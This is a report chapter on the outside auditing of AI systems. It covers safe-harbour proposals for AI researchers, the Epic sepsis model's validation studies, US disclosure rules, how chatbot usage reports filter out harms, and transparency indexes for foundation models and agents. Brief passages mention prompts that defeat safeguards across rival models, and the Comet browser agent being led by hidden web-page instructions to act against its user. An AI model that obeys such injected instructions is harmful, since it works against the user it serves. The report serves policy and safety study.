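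In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, usually keep the details confidential for up to 90 days, and stop testing if they came across other people's private data. The company must not be the only judge of good faith, since it could then withdraw the protection from anyone whose findings it disliked.

One objection is that criminals would pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer this convincingly for lawsuits: a court can look at what people did, and anyone who misused a flaw or broke the disclosure rules would get no protection. Protecting researchers' accounts is harder, because the company has to decide quickly whether a stream of dangerous requests comes from a scientist or an attacker. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profits could vet researchers in advance, as the University of Michigan has done for access to Meta's data. However, no company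 can promise protection from prosecutors, and generating certain images is illegal whatever the purpose.

A year later, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens after a researcher finds a flaw. A prompt that defeats one company's safeguards may also work on its rivals' models, so a private report to a single developer can leave the others exposed. The paper proposes shared infrastructure for passing reports to everyone a flaw might affect. It also calls for disclosure programmes modelled on bug bounties, which software companies pay for reports of security holes, but open to many more kinds of flaw.

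Companies and governments have adopted parts of the 2024 proposal. OpenAI read an early draft and extended its existing safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the exact scope remained unclear. At that time, other developers' safe harbours mostly covered traditional security problems such as account break-ins, and Anthropic and Meta reserved the right to decide alone who was acting in good faith.

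In 2022, the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing researchers. It also defines the research in terms of security flaws, so a study of biased answers might not qualify.

European law has gone further on access. The AI Now Institute notes that the Digital Services Act, in force since 2022, requires audits and gives regulators and vetted researchers more ways to obtain company data. But the Act was written for online platforms, and "Outsider Oversight" criticised the plan to reserve outside access for academics, which would exclude the journalists and campaigners whose audits have often had the most effect. The EU's voluntary 2025 Code of Practice comes closer to a safe harbour, because its signatories promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow certain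 rules.

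## A vendor's accuracy figures checked by a hospital: the Epic sepsis model

Buolamwini and Gebru could test face analysis programs because they knew the right answer for each photograph. A hospital can similarly test software that predicts illness, because its records eventually show which patients became ill. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers tested the Epic sepsis model this way, when hundreds of American hospitals were using it, and found it much less accurate than Epic had reported. Michigan was Epic's customer, so this was a second-party audit.

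### A warning score in the patient's record

Sepsis is a severe response to an infection that damages the body's own organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't tell at first whether a patient has sepsis.

Epic Systems' sepsis model runs inside the company's electronic record software, which 56% of American hospitals and health systems used in 2021. About every 15 minutes, the model turns a patient's age, vital signs, laboratory results, medication and other data into a score from 0 to 100, and a high score alerts the staff. Epic recommended an alert threshold between 5 and 8, and Michigan chose 6. The first version was a logistic regression, a formula that gives each input a fixed weight. Epic built it from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems.

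Three measures matter for judging such a model:

- AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without it; 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect.
- Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that trigger an alert.
- Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that turn out to be sepsis.

Epic told customers in an information sheet that its sepsis model's AUC was between 0.76 and 0.83. Customers could check this figure, whereas chatbot companies' usage reports seldom include any measure of safety.

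### What Michigan found

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a stay as a sepsis case if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or if the patient had a sepsis diagnosis code, two signs of body-wide inflammation and one sign of organ dysfunction within six hours. By this definition, sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%.

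The AUC was 0.63. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18%, yet it missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. Scaled down to 1,000 stays, the results look like this:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is 22 out of 66, or 33%. Positive predictive value is 22 out of 181, or 12%, so staff would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Examining 181 patients at random would be expected to find 12 cases, so the model did nearly twice as well as chance. A simple count of correct answers would be useless here, because a program that never raised an alert would classify 934 of the 1,000 stays correctly, compared with 797 for the model.

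Clinicians had also noticed many of these patients on their own. In 17 of the 22 cases the model caught, the patient received antibiotics before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. The model could therefore have alerted clinicians to about five patients whose treatment was late. In about 18 of the 44 cases it missed, the patient also went without prompt antibiotics.

These figures count each patient once, but the score changes throughout a stay. Healthcare Innovation reported that if staff re-examined patients every time the score passed the threshold, they would have to evaluate 109 patients to find one who would develop sepsis in the next four hours.

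### How both sets of figures could be right

Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic "isn't wrong" and that the two sides define sepsis and its onset differently. Such differences can have a large effect. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version have produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

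Calculating an AUC requires sorting past patients into those who had sepsis and those who did not. Epic used billing codes for this, but hospitals and departments bill differently, and a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised may never get the code. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) also used billing codes to test the model at five Colorado hospitals. The study, which had one author who worked for Epic, counted 18% of stays as sepsis and found an AUC of 0.73, better than the 0.62 of the hospitals' existing warning score. The way sepsis was defined explains only part of the difference from the Michigan result, because the Colorado study covered selected wards, including four intensive care units.

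A higher sepsis rate also raises the positive predictive value, even if the model is no better at telling patients with sepsis from those without it. Suppose the model kept its Michigan sensitivity of 33% and still raised false alarms for 17% of patients without sepsis. If the sepsis rate rose from 7% to 18%, the positive predictive value would rise from 12% to about 30%.

An evaluator must also choose when sepsis begins and which scores to count. Epic dated the onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. In Singh's view, this meant the model was learning to predict what clinicians had recognised and when they recognised it.

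A hypothetical patient arrives at eight in the morning with a score of 3. At noon a doctor suspects an infection and orders antibiotics. Antibiotics are one of the model's inputs, and by one o'clock the score has risen to 9. At three the patient meets the clinical criteria for sepsis. An auditor who counts every score before three o'clock would credit the model with a correct prediction, while an auditor who counts only scores from before the doctor acted would record a missed case.

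In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much the cut-off matters. They used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan and kept the model and the definition of sepsis the same.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
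| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

These results show that timing alone can produce a gap larger than the one between Epic's figures and Michigan's, though they do not reconstruct Epic's own calculation. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. After placing that order, they may learn little from a high score that they don't already suspect.

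Part of the drop occurs because the model has less information early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUC of Epic's model fell further, which suggests that it relied more on what clinicians had done. The strictest cut-off may also be a little unfair to Epic, since a doctor who orders a blood test has not necessarily recognised sepsis.

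Finally, the model's accuracy depends on the hospital. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the first version at four health systems using the same definition of sepsis, and found AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84. A vendor that tested only at the site with the highest AUC could report the figure honestly and still mislead hospitals similar to the site with the lowest. Patients at large specialist hospitals tend to have more complicated illnesses, and sepsis that begins in hospital is harder to predict than sepsis already present on arrival. But the model can also perform poorly in emergency departments. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the first version in two of them and found that it caught only 15% of cases, with a median warning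 time of zero minutes.

### Epic's reply

Epic objected that Michigan had used a hypothetical set-up without the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic said the threshold was low enough for a rapid response team that wants "to cast a wide net", and that a higher one would spare ordinary doctors and nurses many false alarms.

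This is a fair point about the number of alerts, but Michigan's threshold was within Epic's recommended range, and raising it would have made the model miss even more cases. The threshold also cannot have caused the low AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients.

A better argument for Epic's model is that it flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received prompt antibiotics, any of whom might have benefited from an earlier warning. However, it raised about 38 alerts for every such patient it identified. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how staff respond to the alerts, which a study of old records cannot show.

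The company also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which associated the system with a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths. A reduction in deaths is closer to what hospitals care about than an AUC, but other changes in care could have caused it. Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found patients with sepsis did not get antibiotics any sooner when a hospital used the model.

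### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version that uses many decision trees and learns from each hospital's own records. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes how Epic also replaced billing codes with Sepsis-3, a clinical definition based on suspected infection and organ dysfunction.

This time the results supported the vendor's figures. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong, Currey and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2021 study, found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 across 227,091 patient encounters at the four health systems. When they counted only scores from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics or relevant tests, the AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

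Even so, most alerts were false. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the positive predictive value was 13% to 26%. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, which had the highest AUC, fewer than 2% of the encounters in the analysis involved sepsis. The model raised false alarms for only 4% of the other patients, but this produced four false alerts for every true one. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital cannot safely copy another's threshold.

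The new results may also somewhat overstate the model's accuracy. The researchers excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases because the second version cannot give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. Their definition of sepsis also required clinicians to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, so it left out patients whose sepsis nobody treated. The study did not examine whether the model saved lives.

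By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of the model, but more than 100 organisations still used the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients.

### The federal disclosure rule

After the 2021 study, Singh called for more oversight of clinical software. In late 2023, the US Department of Health and Human Services finalised the HTI-1 rule. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes it as the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified software, according to the National Law Review.

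From January 2025, developers had to give users 31 facts, called source attributes, about each predictive tool they supplied as part of certified software. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists many of them, including who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, its known risks, its training data, and how its developer validated it. Developers also had to assess and manage the tool's risks. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that users had to be able to open a plain-language description from within the software.

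Officials called these disclosures "model cards", and the California Attorney General compared them to nutrition labels in a February 2026 letter. Epic's customers already had an AUC, so the disclosures alone would not have settled the argument over its model, but the details behind the figure would have been useful. A hospital that knew how a vendor had labelled sepsis, and at which hospitals it had tested the model, could judge whether the figure was likely to apply to its own patients.

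The requirement lasted less than two years. The department proposed removing it in a second rule, HTI-5, citing a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The final rule, announced on October 26, 2026, removed 14 of the certification programme's 60 criteria instead of the 34 proposed. But it still eliminated the model cards, as Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule*, and it also removed the duty to manage risks.

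ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of the rule from the department's health technology office, was published on October 28, and most of the changes take effect 60 days later. The disclosure requirement was therefore still formally in force in early December 2026, with about three weeks left.

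## Company usage reports and why they seldom measure safety

Hospitals could check Epic's accuracy figure against their own patients. The companies behind the leading chatbots also regularly publish figures, but mostly about how many people use a product and what they ask it to do. The reports seldom cover how often the product gives dangerous help or leaves a user worse off.

### What the companies count

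Anthropic began publishing its Economic Index in February 2025. The first edition sorted conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, by occupation, and Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reported that 37.2% of queries fell under computer and mathematical jobs. In the January 2026 edition, *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) measured how complex the tasks were, what skills they involved, how much autonomy people gave Claude, how well it succeeded, and whether the purpose was work, education or personal. Of these, success comes closest to measuring quality, but competently helping someone run a scam could count as success. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) added hourly usage patterns and labels for what each conversation produced.

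OpenAI's main study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), followed the consumer product from its launch to July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. The company now publishes regular figures called Signals, which it describes as a way to bring transparency to debates about AI's role in the economy. According to *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026), decisions made up 21.6% of American work requests in the October 2026 release, and requests for advice had risen from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year. *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reported that about one in five consumer messages sought information.

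Business customers also get dashboards, which typically show active users, messages and cost. Suppose an insurer learns that 900 of its 1,000 claims handlers used a chatbot last month, sending 60,000 messages at a cost of $30,000. It would see the same three numbers whether the chatbot had given 5 wrong answers about coverage or 5,000. Some vendors let a business export its employees' conversations, but the insurer would have to read a sample and count the errors itself.

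Outsiders struggle to confirm even company figures on AI use at work. *Worker AI Use Logs Correlate 0.11 With Actual Tasks* (Voss, 2026) describes a working paper by Bick and colleagues that compared chat logs from OpenAI and Microsoft with surveys of workers. The correlation between the tasks in the logs and the tasks people reported was as low as 0.10, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The logs showed no use for directing an organisation's operations, a category that covers 43% of workers. The mismatch doesn't prove that the companies counted wrongly, since people may misremember what they use AI for, but the two sources give very different pictures.

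### How a private conversation becomes a percentage

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic built a tool called Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, to study conversations without having staff read them. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains how it works. If a man asked a chatbot to write messages that would frighten his former partner into answering him, his request could disappear from the published figures at any of five steps.

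For the studies in the appendix, Anthropic first sampled about 250,000 conversations at a time from people on its Free, Pro and Max plans. It left out business customers and the API, through which other companies build Claude into their own products. If the man was using one of those products, his conversation could not be in the sample.

Next, the company may filter the sample by subject. For the first Economic Index, Anthropic took about a million conversations from a seven-day period. Deep Ganguli, who led the company's societal impacts team, told Axios that it kept "only conversations that are actually about work". This filter would have removed the request about threatening a former partner, because it isn't about work.

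A model then reads each remaining conversation and answers fixed questions about it, such as what task the user is working on. For the man's request, it might answer "writing personal messages", which is true but leaves out the threat. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) describes how Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have all matched conversations to O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of tasks in different occupations. O\*NET is useful for studying work, but it has no category for intimidation.

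In the fourth step, the tool groups similar answers into clusters, and Claude writes a description of each. The threats might end up in the same cluster as apologies and wedding invitations. Readers see the description and the percentage but cannot see which answers the category contains. A study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, also titled *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), raises this problem about company reports in general.

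Finally, the tool drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts, because a description of a very small group might identify someone. The appendix doesn't give the minimum, but if it were 200 conversations in a sample of 250,000, a kind of misuse that appeared 199 times would be left out of the results. If the product handled 100 million conversations a week, those 199 would represent almost 80,000 conversations that week.

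A researcher could keep the threats visible by asking directly whether the user wants to intimidate someone. But questions about harm can also produce figures that are too high. Anthropic warns that if a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however small. The instructions for describing clusters also slightly favour clear descriptions of harmful behaviour. Anthropic therefore advises researchers to include an answer such as "nothing notable", or to use a separate classifier to select conversations of concern before grouping them.

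### What a work filter removed from public conversations

In August 2026, researchers tested how much usage data can hide when it is filtered for work-related conversations. Their project, the AI Observatory, combines conversations that users had agreed to share. Anka Reuel of Stanford led it with Shayne Longpre, who had led the proposals for protecting outside testers. Guo reports in *We still don't know how people are really using AI* (*MIT Technology Review*) that the collection contains 24,521 conversations from seven existing datasets, which about 5,000 people held with 52 models between 2023 and 2025. Reuel told Guo, referring to the companies' own reports, "There is no independent source to corroborate it."

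When the team applied Anthropic's work-focused method to the whole collection, the method removed 48% of the conversations. According to MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026), which summarises Guo's article, health or relationships came up in 44.2% of the removed conversations, compared with 31.2% in "Anthropic's analysis". Harassment and hate came up in 27.5% of the removed conversations, compared with 5.66% in that analysis, and sexual content in 16.7%, compared with 2.4%.

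"Anthropic's analysis" could mean either the conversations that the filter kept or Anthropic's own published data. The numbers fit the first reading better. It would put health or relationships in about 37% of the Observatory's conversations overall, and *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026), which applied the project's categories to three of the same public sources, found 35% to 37%. On that reading, the filter would have the following effect on 1,000 conversations:

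| Material in the conversation | Removed | Kept | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health or relationships | 212 | 162 | 57% |
| Harassment or hate | 132 | 29 | 82% |
| Sexual content | 80 | 12 | 87% |
| All conversations | 480 | 520 | 48% |

The filter would thus remove about half of all conversations but more than four fifths of those with harassment, hate or sexual content. These labels describe what a conversation contained and don't show whether anyone was harmed. Many people who ask about their health presumably get useful answers.

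Anthropic can reasonably argue that an economic index should study the economy. It told Guo that its reports follow its research teams' specific questions, and that independent research matters. OpenAI did not respond. The filter also no longer applies to the whole index. MINT Research notes that by January 2026, Anthropic was classifying 46% of consumer conversations as work and counting personal and educational use separately. The newer editions cover more kinds of use, but they still don't report a rate of harm.

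The 48% figure also depends on whose conversations the Observatory collected. People may be reluctant to donate their most sensitive chats, which would make such material look rarer than it is. Other sources may attract more of it. By the project's own categories, adult or illicit topics appeared in 10.4% of conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset from a website where people could try many models for free, but in only 1.8% of those from ShareGPT, which consists of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* also found that a simple classifier could usually tell which of two datasets a conversation came from, even with the chatbot's answers hidden. It was right 89% of the time for LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareChat, another public collection, so neither dataset can represent the general public.

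Researchers who release conversations also remove some of the harmful ones. WildChat, one of the Observatory's main sources, contains conversations from free chatbots whose users agreed to publication. Its later version began with about 4.8 million conversations, and the public release has about 3.2 million after filtering for toxic content.

Larger volunteer samples are now available. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from an American panel, collected between July 2025 and June 2026. Health was the most common subject, at one in ten conversations, peaking at about one in eight around five and six in the morning. The panel still includes only people willing to share their chats, and it covers only ChatGPT. The Observatory is much smaller but allows comparisons between companies. In its data, coding was more common on Claude and role-play on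 Gemini, while misinformation was concentrated on Grok.

### What three outside teams could ask Anthropic's data

Company data would solve the problem of relying on volunteers. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups study some of its usage data: a Stanford laboratory, an Oxford laboratory and METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Each designed a study of roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic (2026) believes these were the first public, independent studies that outside researchers had run on an AI company's own usage data.

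The Stanford team studied how people divide work with Claude and found that in more than half of the conversations, people handed over work that affects others or is hard to undo. Oxford studied how users feel during conversations and how this relates to Claude's behaviour. METR is using conversations with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to estimate how much time newer models save. All three subjects matter, and the Stanford result shows that mistakes could be serious, but none of the studies set out to measure how often Claude causes harm.

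The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them on Anthropic's servers, and the researchers received descriptions of clusters with counts. Because they never saw the conversations, they couldn't check whether Claude had understood them correctly, so they first tried their questions on WildChat, whose conversations are public. This helped only partly, because people use WildChat more casually than they use Claude, and some questions that had worked on WildChat gave misleading results on Claude conversations. Anthropic removed the results of one Oxford question because it suspected that poor wording had distorted them.

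The agreements let Anthropic review the work to protect user privacy and its own confidential information, to keep out information that could help people break its rules, and to check accuracy. Otherwise the partners could publish what they liked, including findings that embarrassed the company. Anthropic's staff checked all the clusters before handing them over, and altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of them in each study. Anthropic says it shared most of the clusters that described misuse and held back details of how users had got around its safeguards. It gave the researchers a reason for each change and has published the data they received.

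Anthropic paid to run the tool and chose the partners, all of whom it already knew. The partners chose their questions, but Anthropic's societal impacts team had the final say over which data to share. This is like an audit in which examiners write the interview questions but the company conducts the interviews and hands over a tally of the answers. The pilot still gave outsiders far more than a published report does. But it depended on Anthropic's willingness to take part, and the company found the programme slow and expensive and hasn't decided how far it can expand it.

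Anthropic commissioned an outside privacy check, in which specialists at Imperial College London had two weeks to try to identify users from the released data. They failed, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially. That will better protect users' privacy, but it will also hide more of the rare behaviour that safety researchers want to find.

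### A danger that OpenAI did count

A company can publish a rate for something very sensitive, as OpenAI did in October 2025. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reported more than 800 million weekly users that December, so these rates correspond to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week, respectively.

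These counts cover people who may be in danger, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. Many were probably in distress before they opened the program, and it may have helped some of them. To judge safety, a reader would also need to know how ChatGPT answered them. OpenAI offered some evidence from tests on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. Its automated graders found that the updated model behaved as intended 91% of the time, compared with 77% for its predecessor. Those conversations were harder than ordinary ones, so the 9% failure rate is not a valid estimate for the 1.2 million people.

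Because the signs are so rare, even a small error rate could also distort the estimate. If OpenAI's detection system wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 users who showed no such signs, it would produce about 800,000 false cases a week, two thirds of the reported total. Missed cases would make the estimate too low. OpenAI warned that these conversations are hard to detect and measure, and that its estimates could change significantly. An outside auditor would need a sample of both flagged and unflagged conversations to measure the error. Even so, health officials can learn from a rough figure that the problem involves far more than a few isolated cases.

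### Why other harms remain uncounted

A report's purpose explains a lot of what it leaves out. Academics with no product to protect make similar omissions. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) studied how chatbots fail users, yet it excluded WildChat conversations tagged as explicit or adversarial before drawing its sample of 100,000. The companies' reports also omit subjects that are not obviously embarrassing. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared several of them and found that none estimated how much people talk about politics. So a missing harm rate in an economic report isn't evidence of concealment. But a company could publish a safety report alongside its narrow economic one, and purpose doesn't explain why companies so rarely do.

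Privacy is a good reason to withhold conversations but a much weaker reason to withhold rates. CDT, a digital rights group in Washington, warned that sharing chat logs raises serious concerns about privacy and trade secrets (CDT, 2024). OpenAI's percentages, however, don't identify anyone, and Anthropic's own privacy rules allow unflattering findings about large groups, giving the example of a cluster showing that many users want advice on cheating on their partners. Privacy can justify omitting the smallest categories, but not a harm that affects a million people.

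Labelling harm is expensive because it takes judgement and sometimes medical training. Clinicians whom OpenAI asked to assess its model's responses to people in distress agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Some harms don't show up in the logs at all. For instance, a chatbot company rarely learns whether someone followed the chatbot's medical advice and became ill. For misuse, though, companies have already done part of this work. When Anthropic's research tool finds violations, the company passes them to its safeguards team, so it could already publish at least some figures.

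Companies have also not agreed on whether to report rates per user, per conversation or per message. OpenAI's 0.15% is a share of weekly users. The company also reported that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, which sounds much rarer even though the definition is broader. A user who mentions suicide in one of 100 messages counts as a full case in the first figure, but only 1% of their messages count towards the second. A company can therefore make a problem look small by choosing the larger denominator. The lack of a standard makes companies hard to compare, but they could still publish their definitions and all three rates.

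Legal risk may deter companies from publishing rates of harm more than public documents show, because a plaintiff can use a published rate to argue that the company knew about the danger. Yet OpenAI released its figures two months after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued it, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to his death. The lawsuit may even have encouraged disclosure by making silence look worse. Outsiders can't know how often lawyers have blocked a figure without seeing the companies' internal discussions.

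What companies publish is consistent with their commercial interests. On the page for its enterprise report, OpenAI promises "measurable productivity gains" and puts a "Contact sales" link next to the link to the paper. It published its figures on suicidal planning in an announcement that a new version of the model handled such conversations better. Even a company that wants to be candid has reason to hesitate, because the first to publish a harm rate may look more dangerous than rivals that don't measure one, and a company that gets better at detecting harm will seem to be getting worse. In the Anthropic pilot, however, the company gave up control over the conclusions and released data on misuse, which is evidence against the most cynical view of companies' motives.

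Commercial interest probably best explains why companies don't regularly publish harm rates, though it is hard to prove a motive from missing figures. A government could test this explanation by requiring every large provider to report the same harms, with the same definitions and denominators, so that no company would look worse merely because it measured them. CDT argues that policymakers need such information about real use to decide which harms deserve their limited resources and to notice harms nobody has thought to look for.

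## What developers publish about safety: two public indexes

Usage reports describe what people do with a product after its release. Developers publish most of their safety evidence earlier, in the system card, which comes out with a new model and reports the company's tests and safeguards. Customers and policymakers commonly rely on these results instead of running their own tests, as Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) note in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*

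### What an outsider can check in a system card

OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a person's behalf, illustrates what these cards usually contain. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the card covers whether the agent follows OpenAI's usage policies, resists prompts designed to defeat its safeguards, makes up facts and treats groups of people fairly. The card also covers how far the agent could help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, and how well the agent can act on its own.

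Some of a developer's claims are easy to check. ChatGPT Agent attaches a digital signature to each request it sends to a website, and the site's owner can verify the signature with a key that OpenAI publishes. An outsider can also repeat a test if the developer releases the prompts and the code.

Other claims are about events inside the company. Suppose a card reports that a model gave dangerous help in 4 of 1,000 test conversations. An outsider can't tell from the card whether staff tested the version that customers received, or whether they ran another 1,000 conversations and left out the results.

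*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined what 13 developers disclosed about their main models. The table shows how many companies published test results when they released their model and how many gave outsiders the means to repeat the tests.

| Subject of the tests | Published results | Published code and prompts |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | 12 | 2 |
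| Its risks | 4 | 1 |
| How well its safeguards work | 3 | 0 |

Capability results help companies sell a model, but publishing results about risk exposes them to the same legal danger as publishing rates of harm. Even the capability scores are hard to interpret, because no company adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. A model that saw the questions during training may have memorised the answers.

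Some companies also report tests by outsiders, but the outsiders don't always control what the public learns. According to Google DeepMind's description, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the company paid the testers and let them choose their methods, but its own experts rated the severity of the results and wrote the reports.

Cards can become vaguer from one model to the next. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 described how reviewers and automated systems looked for misuse, and how the company warned, suspended or banned repeat offenders. An auditor could check the account records for evidence of all this. Wan and colleagues found much less on the same subject in the card for o3, a later model. The passage they quote states only that the model can refuse to generate an image if a request may violate OpenAI's policies.

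### One hundred questions about disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led from Stanford, has scored AI companies since 2023. (A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model on which people can build many products.) The index is in effect an external audit of disclosure, and its standard is a list of 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release, and 36 cover its use, including monitoring, usage policies and effects on society.

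Wan and colleagues invited 23 companies to take part. Seven submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public sources, using an AI agent to help search. Two people independently scored every indicator for every company and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions. They settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then make corrections or disclose more, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

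The final average was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Anthropic got 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. The scores are for the companies' main models as of May 2025, which newer models have since replaced.

The average in 2024 was 58, but the 17-point drop exaggerates the decline. Only nine indicators were unchanged, and 55 were new. Some also became stricter. A company could previously earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation", but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have. The 2025 edition also added four companies that scored poorly. Among the nine companies in both editions, the average fell by only about six points, from 55 to 49.

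Some companies still showed a real decline. Seven of those nine scored lower than before, with Meta falling from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. In 2024, OpenAI named its computing provider and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data, but neither company disclosed that information in 2025. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, improved greatly.

Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, earning an average of 15% of the available points. They averaged 25% for usage data, 26% for computing power and 29% for the model's impact. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key information about the environmental impact of building their models.

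These subjects matter, but they make the total score a poor guide to what a company reveals about safety. Only ten indicators deal directly with the model's risks and built-in safeguards. Writer earned four of those ten points and OpenAI earned seven, yet Writer's total of 72 was more than double OpenAI's 35. A customer who cares mainly about safety will learn more from the individual answers than from the ranking.

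### Thirty agents, mostly without safety results

An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks, using tools such as a web browser, with little human involvement. Its mistakes can do harm even if no one acts on what it writes. In the first edition of the AI Agent Index, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) found that developers generally described what their agents could do but said little about how they managed the risks.

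Staufer and colleagues found much the same in the second edition, which covers 30 widely used agents as of December 31, 2025. They recorded 45 kinds of information about each agent from public sources, without testing the agents. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, but developers of only four agents sent substantive comments.

The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23. They could document third-party tests only for Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. Agents without published results may still have been tested. The index uses "none found" when the researchers saw no public information, and "none" when they confirmed that something did not exist.

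Only four agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Most of the other developers build on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and those companies' safety tests mainly cover the model. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* quotes one of the index's authors, who complains that many developers "tick the AI safety box" with these tests while revealing little about the agent built on top.

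Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with a built-in agent that can carry out a task without human involvement once started. In 2025, security researchers found that instructions hidden in a web page could make Comet act against its user's wishes. As with the Boeing 737 MAX, the danger comes from a combination of parts, in this case the model, untrusted pages and the user's accounts. Perplexity had published research on preventing such attacks, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet itself.

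### What outside evaluators add

Outsiders can fill some of these gaps. Reuel and colleagues compared the reports that came out with 186 models against 248 later sources, 211 of which were entirely the work of third parties. They looked for seven subjects:

- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content, such as hate speech
- unequal performance across groups
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
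- the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content

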